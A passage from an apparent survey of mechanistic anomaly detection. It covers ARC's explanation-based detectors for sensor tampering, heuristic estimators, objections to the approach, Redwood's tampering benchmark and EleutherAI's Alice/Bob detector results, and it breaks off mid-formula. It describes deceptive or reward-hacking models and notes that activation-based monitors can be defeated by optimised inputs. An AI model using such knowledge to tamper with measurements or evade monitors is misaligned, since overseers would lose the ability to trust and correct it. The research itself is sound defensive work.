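The table applies the procedure to two vaults with ε = 0.001, so a plausibly good sub-explanation must cover at least 0.999 of the behaviour. In the busy vault, the shares are 0.60 for no theft, 0.3995 for a stopped theft and 0.0005 for tampering. In the quiet vault, where thieves are rare, the same shares are 0.9992, 0.0005 and 0.0003.

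| Reasons kept | Busy vault | Plausibly good? | Quiet vault | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.6000 | No | 0.9992 | Yes |
| No theft, stopped theft | 0.9995 | Yes | 0.9997 | Yes |
| No theft, tampering | 0.6005 | No | 0.9995 | Yes |
| Stopped theft, tampering | 0.4000 | No | 0.0008 | No |
| All three | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |

In the busy vault, both plausibly good sub-explanations include stopped thefts, so the detector doesn't flag a plan that stops a thief. One of them leaves out tampering, so the detector flags tampering. In the quiet vault, "no theft" is a plausibly good sub-explanation by itself, but it doesn't account for stopped thefts, so the detector flags them as well as tampering.

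When the reasons don't overlap, the detector flags every input that depends on a reason with a share of ε or less, using only a reason's share to separate good reasons from bad ones. Lowering ε to 0.0004 would fix the quiet vault case, because the detector could still leave out tampering but could no longer leave out stopped thefts. This works only because tampering is rarer than stopped thefts, and the developers would have to be sure that tampering accounts for less than 0.0004 of the behaviour.

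When new inputs come from the same distribution as D, ARC expects false alarms to be mild and manageable. In the quiet vault, the detector would flag only 0.08% of inputs. But many rare mechanisms can together cause frequent alarms. In ARC's extreme case, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, so the detector could leave out whichever mechanism an input relies on and would flag every input. The developers could choose a smaller ε, or they could ask the AI for a large batch of plans that rely on the mechanisms in the same proportions as D. Omitting one mechanism would then leave only about a billionth of the batch unexplained.

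### Adding up the parts

The procedure works only if the detector has a limited choice of sub-explanations. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can sort cases into good and bad in any way.

The earlier formula f = 2a + 2b + h is a sum of this kind. The hidden unit h is 0 throughout D, so f has variance 2 on D, with a and b contributing 1 each. Leaving out either bit would lose half the variance, so every plausibly good sub-explanation keeps both, but it can leave out h. When a is 1, b is 0 and the trigger is present, the terms for a and b cancel, so they account for none of the output's difference from its average, and the detector flags the input. When a and b are both 1 and there is no trigger, these terms account for the whole difference, so the detector does not flag the input.

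Suppose that a sub-explanation could be any selection of cases. One selection is "the usual reasons, except on this input". It covers at least 999,999 of a million trusted inputs, so it is plausibly good, but it doesn't cover the excluded input. Every input has such an exception, so the detector would flag everything. If the rule were reversed, so that an input passes when any plausibly good sub-explanation covers it, every input would pass. With three fixed terms there are only eight combinations, and none of them can single out one input.

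Neural networks are not sums, so ARC needs what it calls a nonlinear form of attribution. At the end of 2022, it was working on backdoors in the special case where covariance propagation correctly predicts a model's variance on D. In that case, an explanation can be a list of covariances to track, and a sub-explanation is a shorter list.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute an output to trusted examples instead of dividing an explanation into reasons. They make small random changes to a model's weights and measure whether the model's loss on the new input rises and falls with its loss on those examples.

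### Where the causes of two sensors meet

ARC considers false alarms more serious when the AI has to do something new. If D contains no attempted thefts, stopped thefts make up none of D, so the detector can leave them out no matter how small ε is.

A detector with this flaw could still be useful. The AI could use methods that no person understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera through the usual mechanism. Developers who mainly worry about a model turning against them might accept an alarm in every unfamiliar situation, then pause the system and investigate. But this would not be enough if pausing could cause a catastrophe, or if people couldn't judge the case even after the alarm.

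With a single sensor, ARC sees no way to specify which point along the chain of causes matters, so it proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond's presence then causes both the camera image and the plate's reading, even when a defence has stopped a thief. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings' nearest common cause is the thief, who is further back in the chain.

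Suppose that in D nobody ever tries to steal the diamond, but its owner takes it out half the time. Each sensor then shows the diamond in half the cases, and the two always agree. If they were independent, both would show it in only a quarter of cases. The difference between one half and one quarter is their covariance, which comes entirely from variation in whether the diamond is there. Any plausibly good sub-explanation of "both sensors show the diamond" must therefore include the link from the diamond's presence to the sensors' agreement.

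For a new input, ARC also requires the sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading separately. The detector then searches for the qualifying sub-explanation that accounts for as little of the sensors' agreement as possible.

| Link in the explanation | Kept if a defence stops a thief | Kept if a thief tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence → diamond is there | Yes, to account for each reading | Not needed |
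| Diamond → camera and plate | Yes | Yes |
| Variation in diamond → agreement | Yes, to cover D | Yes, to cover D |
| Tampering → camera, tampering → plate | Not needed | Yes, to account for each reading |
| Variation in tampering → agreement | Not needed | No |

When there is tampering, the detector can explain each reading while treating their agreement as a coincidence, so it raises an alarm. It can't treat the agreement as a coincidence when a defence succeeds. Explaining the readings then requires the link from the defence to the diamond, and explaining D requires the link from the diamond to the agreement. Together, these links explain the agreement, so the detector raises no alarm even though D contains no similar defence.

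This works only if the full explanation already contains the link from defence to diamond, and that link may never have operated on D. A good enough replica would also be a problem, because a single fake object that produced both the right image and the right weight would be a common cause of the two readings, much as the diamond normally is.

ARC suggests testing the idea in a grid world with two cameras that report colour and a pressure plate that reports weight. A robot can push the diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The detector would have to distinguish plans that keep the diamond in place from plans that put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. ARC expects training a model to tell these plans apart would work, but doing it through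 anomaly detection would be much harder. ARC put the two-sensor idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

### Predicting the output from the explanation

The papers on heuristic estimators suggest a test that does not search through sub-explanations. Christiano and colleagues consider a model M with low average loss L on D. First, they look for a set of arguments Π that leads the estimator G to predict this low loss. In symbols, the following estimate should be low:

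G( E[L(x, M(x))] | Π ), with the average taken over D.

Without any arguments, the estimator should treat M as a network with random weights and predict a high loss. Suppose M answers yes-or-no questions, and its loss is 1 for each answer that its overseers mark as wrong. The estimate might then start at 0.5 and fall to 0.02 once the estimator has the arguments. M then gets a low loss on a new input x*, and the estimator calculates

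G( L(x*, M(x*)) | Π ).

If the estimate is again about 0.02, the reasons for M's good performance on D also account for its performance on x*. If it is still near 0.5, M must have done well on x* for some other reason, so the detector flags x*. The paper's example is an AI that manages money. Its loss is low on D because it makes good financial decisions, but on x* because it launders money in a way that the loss function doesn't capture.

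Running the model on x* would give its loss but wouldn't show whether the reasons from D were enough to produce it. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, therefore proposes predicting the result from the explanation. He also compares the test with looking for outliers among the model's activations. A simple outlier test treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the output much more than others, and it may miss anomalies that are not a linear function of the activations. Neyman hopes to use the explanation to find the features that matter, such as the product of three activations, and look for outliers among those.

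The earlier example of two coin flips, a and b, and their product, c, shows why this could help. If a new input has a = +1, b = +1 and c = −1, each value and each pair of values is common on D, but the product of all three is −1 instead of the usual +1.

If the arguments in Π cover everything that happens on D, including rare tampering, they may also predict that a tampered video will look good, and the estimator test would then miss the tampering. ε was meant to address this. The test needs arguments that explain the usual behaviour but leave out the rare mechanisms. It also needs a satisfactory estimator, which nobody has yet.

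Christiano and colleagues also describe a simpler problem, *safe distillation*, which doesn't rely on the idea of a normal reason. Developers have a trusted slow model s and an untrusted fast model f, whose outputs are similar on D. The arguments in Π now explain this similarity. For a new input x*, the estimator predicts s(x*) from the arguments and a record of f's computations on x*, without running s. If this prediction differs from f(x*), the detector raises an alarm. An anomaly here is an input on which the outputs of s and f differ, which anyone can check by running s.

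### The premises and the objections to them

The argument from explanations to a working detector has four premises:

- A heuristic explanation exists for the model's behaviour on D.
- An algorithm can find that explanation at a reasonable cost.
- The explanation divides into parts, and it is possible to calculate how much each part contributes on a single input.
- The parts that account for the behaviour on D also account for the behaviour on a new input exactly when that behaviour is acceptable.

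Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, raises objections that bear on all of them.

Christiano thinks neural networks very likely have explanations. Matolcsi questions what these explanations would have to contain. In safe distillation, for example, both models might use Google Search or consult people. The reason they usually agree would then depend on what is on the web and how people behave, so it couldn't be a precise mathematical statement about the models. In 2026, ARC replied to a more general form of this problem. It accepts that facts about the world have to come from data, and requires only the analysis of the model to be mechanistic. The justification is that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the world that way, except that someone might poison the data. ARC has spent little time on the details.

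**Finding the explanation.** Matolcsi is very pessimistic about safe distillation, even when it's clear what counts as an anomaly. His example compares a fast chess network with a slow program that searches every possible line of play. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how to match the network's activations to steps in the search. He sees the same difficulty when one model answers immediately and the other reasons at length in words.

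In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critic adds that the search for an explanation would have to focus on explaining any hidden scheming, which may contribute nothing to the model's performance, without also explaining countless other details that contribute nothing.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that ARC expects it could in principle explain a chess network, though he thinks this would be about as hard as explaining a language model. An estimator with such an explanation would never report that the network isn't trying, but it would estimate a lower chance of winning for games in which the network had decided to play badly. The example describes what a successful explanation would do without showing how to find one, and Christiano puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50%.

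**Dividing the plan into parts.** Matolcsi describes a later proposal from ARC that relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest plan might let the thief take the diamond, but all the cameras would still show that it was gone. Deleting half of a tampering plan might make one camera show the diamond and another an empty vault. If a predictor gave inconsistent pictures for some part of a plan, that would reveal tampering.

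He thinks the idea is clever but doubts that it needs heuristic explanations. Researchers could already look for inconsistencies by deleting parts of a plan or adding noise to a model's activations. Checking every combination would be impossible, since a plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 of them. But he expects a more efficient search would probably work.

Matolcsi's stronger objection is that the AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. If half of the hiring plan were deleted, probably nobody would come, so the pictures would still agree. ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an explanation of an honest defence also has parts like "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi has no idea what the cameras would show if that part were deleted. He concedes that he may have misunderstood the proposal.

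The two-sensor remedy is a partial answer. Its sub-explanations must still account for each sensor's reading, so they can't leave out gravity if the readings depend on it. The detector can leave out only what makes the readings agree. Nobody has shown how to separate what makes the readings agree from what accounts for each one in a real network.

**Matching what people would accept.** Suppose a thief attacks with nanobots, and the AI builds its own nanobots to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. D contained no nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this defense as the usual explanation and still count tampering as unusual. Others at ARC agreed that such cases would probably cause false alarms, but expected them to be rarer than he did. He feared an alarm every time a thief used a slightly different drill. He also doubts that the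 disagreement means much until someone has an algorithm to test.

The fragility test can wrongly flag an honest AI if a thief tries to tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. Deleting half of its actions might leave some cameras unprotected, and the thief would then make them show a false picture. The cameras' pictures would no longer match, so the test would flag the AI even though it was preventing the tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

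Matolcsi's more fundamental objection, which resembles Filan's, is that a deceptive model may be seeking power both when it behaves well in training and when it later betrays its developers. Defining "the usual reason" narrowly enough to catch the betrayal could bring back the false alarms. The model might also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely new.

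The ε procedure can tolerate a little bad behaviour in D, but it fails if a bad motive drives everything the model does there. If the model always acts on D in pursuit of power, a sub-explanation that omits this motive can't explain any of its behaviour, so it can't be plausibly good. ARC's focus on explaining why the outputs vary could help, because the motive stays constant in training and a sub-explanation could then omit it. Whether this works depends on how the explanation divides up the computation, which ARC hasn't defined.

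Christiano has since suggested a question that doesn't involve usual reasons. Developers could ask an estimator how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated the current situation. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also fool the investigators. In that case, he says, developers would still need to refer to the causes of observations, not just the observations themselves.

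ARC's list of test cases for language models could provide evidence on whether mechanisms can be separated. For example, a model might output that at least one of two statements is true because it represents the first as true, or because it represents the second as true. A character in a story might scream from fear or excitement. Separating such cases without seeing examples of both kinds would support the claim that explanations divide into usable parts. It would provide little evidence about whether the divisions match what people would accept, because both mechanisms in each pair are harmless.

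### The position in 2026

In ARC's main plan for 2026, an estimator predicts how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model until that prediction is acceptably low. Anomaly detection is an optional addition that ARC has mostly set aside for now. Mike Winer, who wrote ARC's overview, says the hope for anomaly detection has neither a well-defined conjecture nor serious evidence behind it. He can't begin to say how it would work and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

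Winer still thinks a working method would be very valuable. He calls it a cure for deceptive alignment and for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. It could also help developers specify what they want from an AI, by distinguishing a world that is good from one that only looks good because someone has hacked the cameras.

Christiano still expects explanations to help. He thinks someone who understood why a model's predictions are accurate in training could tell when they would stop being accurate, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He also thinks explanations would let developers define a loss function by the causes of what they observe, so that training could reward the diamond's presence instead of its image. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects the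 main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all, and he refers readers to the 2022 essay for the basic intuition. When a commenter asked how a loss function would keep its intended meaning, he replied that his ideas for identifying the diamond as the cause of the sensor readings were "far from a complete story".

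## Anomaly detectors tested on language models

ARC proposed that a detector divide an explanation of the model into sub-explanations, but nobody yet has an explanation of a language model that would allow this. Most detectors tested so far use statistics of the model's activations instead. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al., 2024) presents this work as a complement to ARC's theory. Researchers can build increasingly hard tests without first defining a "reason", and if the theory ever produces a practical algorithm, they can run it on the same tests.

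### Distance from the usual activations

To build a detector, developers usually run the model on trusted inputs and record its activations at one or more layers. They fit a simple distribution to these activations, often using just their mean and covariance matrix. They then give each new input a score that increases with the distance of its activations from this distribution. This method doesn't require any examples of anomalies.

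A common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a set of activations is from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction. If μ is the list of trusted averages and Σ is the table of covariances, the distance of a new list of activations z is

√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

For a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For two activations, it also depends on their covariance. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted inputs, with a covariance of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average on an ordinary graph, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

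The distance uses only averages and covariances, so it can miss an input where every pair of activations is normal but three activations form an impossible combination, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

Researchers usually report a detector's *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many anomalies. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and developers accept false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch half of the anomalies, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about a fifth.

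### Tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research turned ARC's vault into an early benchmark for language models. In one of their four datasets, each input is a short Python program that puts a diamond in a vault and then runs a few commands from a protector and a robber. The three measurements that follow are the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

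In one program, the robber removes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains, and the protector has overwritten the code that reports the shine and the description. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, which makes this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is still there.

The trusted programs use 29 simple command templates that never produce a fake positive. The untrusted programs can also use 76 harder templates, and 10% of those in the training data are fake positives. A model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to separate real from fake positives without using the untrusted programs' true labels.

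Another dataset consists of stories about an AI that must meet a profit target and may deceive its auditor. In the third, the task is to decide whether a text meets a condition, but other changes to the text can imitate the signs that it does. The fourth contains computer functions that may pass every test case and still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

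Most of the techniques train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. One probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, in the hope that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. ARC's two-sensor idea also assumes that tampering must affect each sensor separately. Another technique, dirtiness probing, is closer to anomaly detection. It trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that real positives look more like the trusted ones than fake positives do.

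On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines but did worse than a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, the probe for disagreeing measurements did best but was far from perfect. No technique made much progress on the computer functions, which Roger and colleagues consider closest to a problem developers will soon face. This failure is hard to interpret because the model was not very good at predicting the test results, and failed tampering in this dataset leaves no strong evidence behind.

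Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work when Jenner and his collaborators surveyed the field. The research group EleutherAI ran its own experiments with a similar split between easy trusted inputs and harder untrusted ones.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI trains "quirky" models to answer correctly in one context and by a fallible rule in another. In the original version, from December 2023, the model answers as accurately as it can when a prompt begins with "Alice" and uses the fallible rule when it begins with "Bob". If that rule were to check only the last digit of a sum, the model would wrongly accept 23 + 45 = 78. It would also accept 23 + 45 = 68, which would be a mechanistic anomaly because the model would have reached the correct answer by the fallible rule.

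A simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original tasks. But as EleutherAI later pointed out, a detector could get a perfect score on these tasks just by noticing the name in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted each detector on prompts with four of the Alice-like names, then tested it on prompts with 12 other names of each kind. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. Detection was at least as hard with the extra names on every task but one.

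The experiments used two small open models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, both trained separately on each task. The tasks include five kinds of arithmetic, the populations and hemispheres of cities, science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

An *online* detector learns only from the trusted inputs, so it has to recognise an anomaly the first time one appears. An *offline* detector also learns from the whole batch of test inputs, which aren't labelled as normal or anomalous. Offline detection suits cases where developers can tolerate some failures while they improve the detector.

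The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for some of the detectors. *Attribution* estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. A *sparse autoencoder* describes activations as a list of features, like a crosscoder, but for one layer instead of many.

| Detector | What gives an input a high score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Activations far from the trusted average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
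| Activations, local outlier factor | Activations in a sparser region than their nearest trusted neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Unusual effects of attention heads on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Unusual effects of attention heads on a probe that predicts the answer | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count | Many features that were never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |
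| Misconception probe | Activations like those for common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | An answer that shifts when the prompt suggests "no" | 0.506 | – |
| Quantum entropy (offline) | Activations far from the trusted average, especially in directions where the test inputs vary unusually | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. The next table covers only the online detectors. Its "best" columns show the result from whichever detector did best on each task, a choice developers could not make without labelled anomalies.

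| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878† | 0.890 | 0.999† | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524† | 0.952 | 0.583† |
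| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529† | 0.957 | 0.558† |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415† | 0.642 | 0.572† |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

† The model did not properly learn to answer differently for Bob.

For each arithmetic task, at least one detector works almost perfectly, but Johnston and colleagues found none that worked across all models and tasks. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scores 0.957 on NLI when applied to attribution, but 0.513, close to guessing, when applied to activations. On sentiment, it does better with activations (0.658) than with attribution (0.432). Quantum entropy scores 0.975 on sentiment and 1.000 on population, but only 0.637 on SciQ.

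SciQ was an unusually hard test by accident. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test inputs differed sharply from the trusted ones. But the population dataset was just as imbalanced, and the detectors for Mistral still worked there.

Llama's low averages exaggerate how badly the detectors failed, because they include the three tasks on which the model had hardly any quirk to detect. Without those tasks, the average for the local outlier factor on Llama's activations rises from 0.762 to 0.843. The results on population and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on both. On population, no online detector did much better than guessing.

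### Measuring what affects the answer

Attribution is closer to ARC's idea than a plain distance between activations, because it accounts for whether an activation matters to the output. EleutherAI used *attribution patching*, which estimates how the output would change if an activation had a different value, such as its average. The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the output's sensitivity to it.

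In the toy network whose output is X times Y, suppose X is 2 and Y is 4, so the output is 8. Each increase of 1 in X adds 4 to the output, so the method estimates that replacing X with its average of 1 would lower the output by 4. This estimate is exact, but the method assumes that the output changes at a constant rate, and it can be badly wrong when the rate varies. For example, if a unit squares its input of 2, replacing that input with 0 lowers the output by 4, but the method estimates a fall of 8.

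According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. The success on NLI shows that attribution methods can detect differences that activation distances miss. They also helped on Llama's sentiment task, where the probe-shift detector scored 0.741 and Mahalanobis distance 0.541. But simply combining attribution and activation features brought no overall improvement.

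Changing the scoring rule made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. The Mahalanobis results correlated at only 0.60 with those for an attribution detector.

For most tasks, detection depended on how far apart the model's average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the total variance. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two averages was less than 1% of that variance, and few did badly when it was more than 10%. Developers can't use this measure to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI looked for substitutes in the model's outputs, but found only weak correlations.

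EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and held out Llama to test them. Its *mad research update 2* calls the outcome discouraging, because a model could apparently develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help either. One used a normalising flow, a trained function that reshapes the distribution of activations into a simpler one, but Mahalanobis distances calculated afterwards gave almost the same results as before. EleutherAI then lowered the work's priority until it had a substantially new approach.

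### A new topic or a new mechanism

A distance score rises when activations are unusual for any reason. Suppose one activation depends on a question's topic and another on the method the model uses to answer it. On trusted inputs, the two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A harmless question on a new topic might have activations of 6 and 0, while a question on a familiar topic that the model answers by an unusual method might have 0 and 4. Their Mahalanobis distances are 6 and 4, so the harmless question looks more anomalous. In ARC's proposal, the topic would matter only if it changed which parts of the explanation accounted for the output.

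Activations shift with the subject matter. EleutherAI examined the main directions of variation in Mistral's middle-layer activations on the population task. One direction separated Alice's prompts from Bob's. Another separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions, even when the model answered both normally. The second direction may have tracked city size, since the hard questions were about smaller places.

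AUROC can hide the resulting false alarms. Alice's and Bob's test questions are equally hard, so if difficulty raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if developers had set an alarm threshold using the trusted questions, the detector might flag every test question.

Equal difficulty makes the comparison between Alice and Bob fairer, and the detectors were not just flagging wrong answers. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer, compared with 0.790 when their answers differed. The same-answer case matters most for mechanistic anomalies because the output can't be used to detect them.

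The detectors may still have been recognising the kind of name in the prompt rather than the method behind the answer. Training encouraged the model to represent whether a name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and a detector could pick up that difference even for names it had not encountered before. Mistral's results on modular addition support this explanation. The best detector scored 0.999 although the model had failed to learn Bob's behaviour properly, which is hard to explain if the detector was responding only to a different way of working out the answer.

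The model might also calculate both answers every time and choose between them at the end. EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts on a few tasks, and found that a connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large part in switching behaviour. This suggests that the important difference could be small and come late in the network, but swapping activations isn't a detection method because it requires known examples of Bob.

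Newer methods try to avoid treating every departure from normal alike. Keenan and colleagues attribute an output to trusted examples instead of measuring distances between activations. For images, *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a detector's anomaly signal into features. Another AI model labels each feature as a sign of an anomaly, a distraction or uncertain, and the method strengthens the anomaly features and suppresses the distractions. A similar step could reduce false alarms caused by a change of topic in a language model. But it would rely on an AI's description of each feature, which ARC's approach was meant to make unnecessary, and the paper's detector detects unusual images, not unusual mechanisms.

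None of these experiments tests ARC's proposal, because none of the detectors uses an explanation of why the model behaves as it does on trusted inputs. The failures on Llama show that simple statistics can miss a real change in behaviour, but they don't show that an explanation would catch it.

The quirky models also differ from the deceptive models that motivated the research. EleutherAI trained them on many examples of Bob's behaviour, whereas Jenner and his collaborators point out that a scheming model might behave badly without any training examples of that behaviour. The change inside such a model could be easier or harder to detect. High scores on ordinary test inputs also do not imply that a detector is secure against an adversary, since models or inputs optimised against an activation-based monitor can defeat it.

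### Finding the mechanisms first

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that anomaly detection mainly needs better ways of separating a network into parts. A detector can't reliably detect an unusual mechanism unless its developers know what counts as one mechanism. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods identify which features are active on an input. The survey distinguishes these features from mechanisms, which are in the network's weights and turn some activations into others. Two inputs could activate the same feature through different mechanisms, just as a fire alarm can ring because of smoke or because someone pressed the button.

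EleutherAI's results fit this view, since its sparse-autoencoder features performed no better than raw activations. The results are not decisive, because EleutherAI trained the autoencoder on the original Llama model, before Llama learned to imitate Bob. The autoencoder might therefore have missed any features that the later training created.

The survey agrees with ARC that people may not need a detailed description of each mechanism if a detector can tell when an unusual one is operating. It also reports a problem with building detectors from existing interpretability work. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit for a task by how well it reproduces the network's average performance. Such a circuit can match the average closely and still approximate the network poorly on individual inputs, where an anomaly detector has to use it.

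## Estimating behaviour without trusting samples

ARC now prioritizes using explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if this happens too rarely to show up in tests.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output of the model being trained and return 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The developers then search for a distribution of inputs on which the model causes as many catastrophes as possible, while training the model to cause as few as possible. Both steps require estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs, which equals the detector's average output. Random sampling estimates this probability very slowly when catastrophes are rare.

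Suppose someone examines the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold together. They learn enough about the model and its inputs to see that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds with probability one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million runs, or fewer if someone understands why each condition holds as often as it does.

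This estimate can replace sampling only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and 3 million ordinary samples would probably include an example. A mistaken explanation can therefore give a much worse estimate than sampling with no explanation.

Even with better estimates, a model smarter than the catastrophe detector might fool it, so ARC plans to add an anomaly detector and train the model to avoid setting off either one. The distribution of inputs also has to include some that nobody can produce. For example, a model might behave catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. ARC would like to train this behaviour out of the model without finding the factors.

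### What makes an estimate mechanistic

A *mechanistic* estimate is deductive in the sense described earlier, so it does not rely on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The network is then run on 100 different inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs and keeps its default of 0 for all the others, which gives 100/2^n, or about 0.00000009 when n is 30.

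If the network outputs 1 on every input, the estimator could return 1 only after receiving an explanation of why. ARC believes that such an explanation must exist and be short.

The rule also applies inside a network. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, ARC doesn't allow an estimator to assume that they always do. Deception could arise from how a model's components interact, so trusting samples of those interactions would be risky. ARC would like to divide the model into simple pieces that can't "conspire", which in practice often means writing the estimate as a sum of terms that nobody has reason to think are correlated.

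A mechanistic estimator can still examine randomly chosen cases. ARC gives the example of assigning +1 to each whole number with an even number of prime factors and −1 to each with an odd number, then estimating the average up to 2^30. Suppose the values of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the unchecked values as cancelling out gives 40/2^30, which is almost zero.

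This time the mechanistic estimate is probably far better. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is about 0.00003 above or below zero, while the typical error from 1,000 samples is about 0.03. Mathematicians have proved that the values balance out in the long run, but not that they behave independently. If they don't, ARC expects some argument to explain why and correct the estimate.

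ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though its researchers think they agree well enough about individual cases to use the word as a guide.

### The matching sampling principle

The *matching sampling principle* (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can be as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of compute.

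To motivate estimating behaviour without relying on samples, ARC uses the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits. Treating all its signals as independent gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would be enough to notice the difference. By the no-coincidence principle, a gap this large across 2^100 inputs must have a reason. For example, several gates might share inputs. Given an explanation of the resulting correlations, the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit.

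Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those 10 bits, and the estimator can try every combination. If there is only time to try 512, the estimator can assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error would be about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs. The gain is modest because the circuit has no further structure to use.

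To state the principle formally, let θ be a network's weights, M_θ(x) its output on input x, and π an explanation. The tolerance ε sets how accurate the estimate must be. ARC's first version says that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
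- ( G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)] )² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. Its squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the output's variance, which is the squared error expected from averaging 10,000 random samples.

This version has a loophole, since π could simply contain the correct average for G to copy. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator must then predict the average output for that c. The condition on the error becomes

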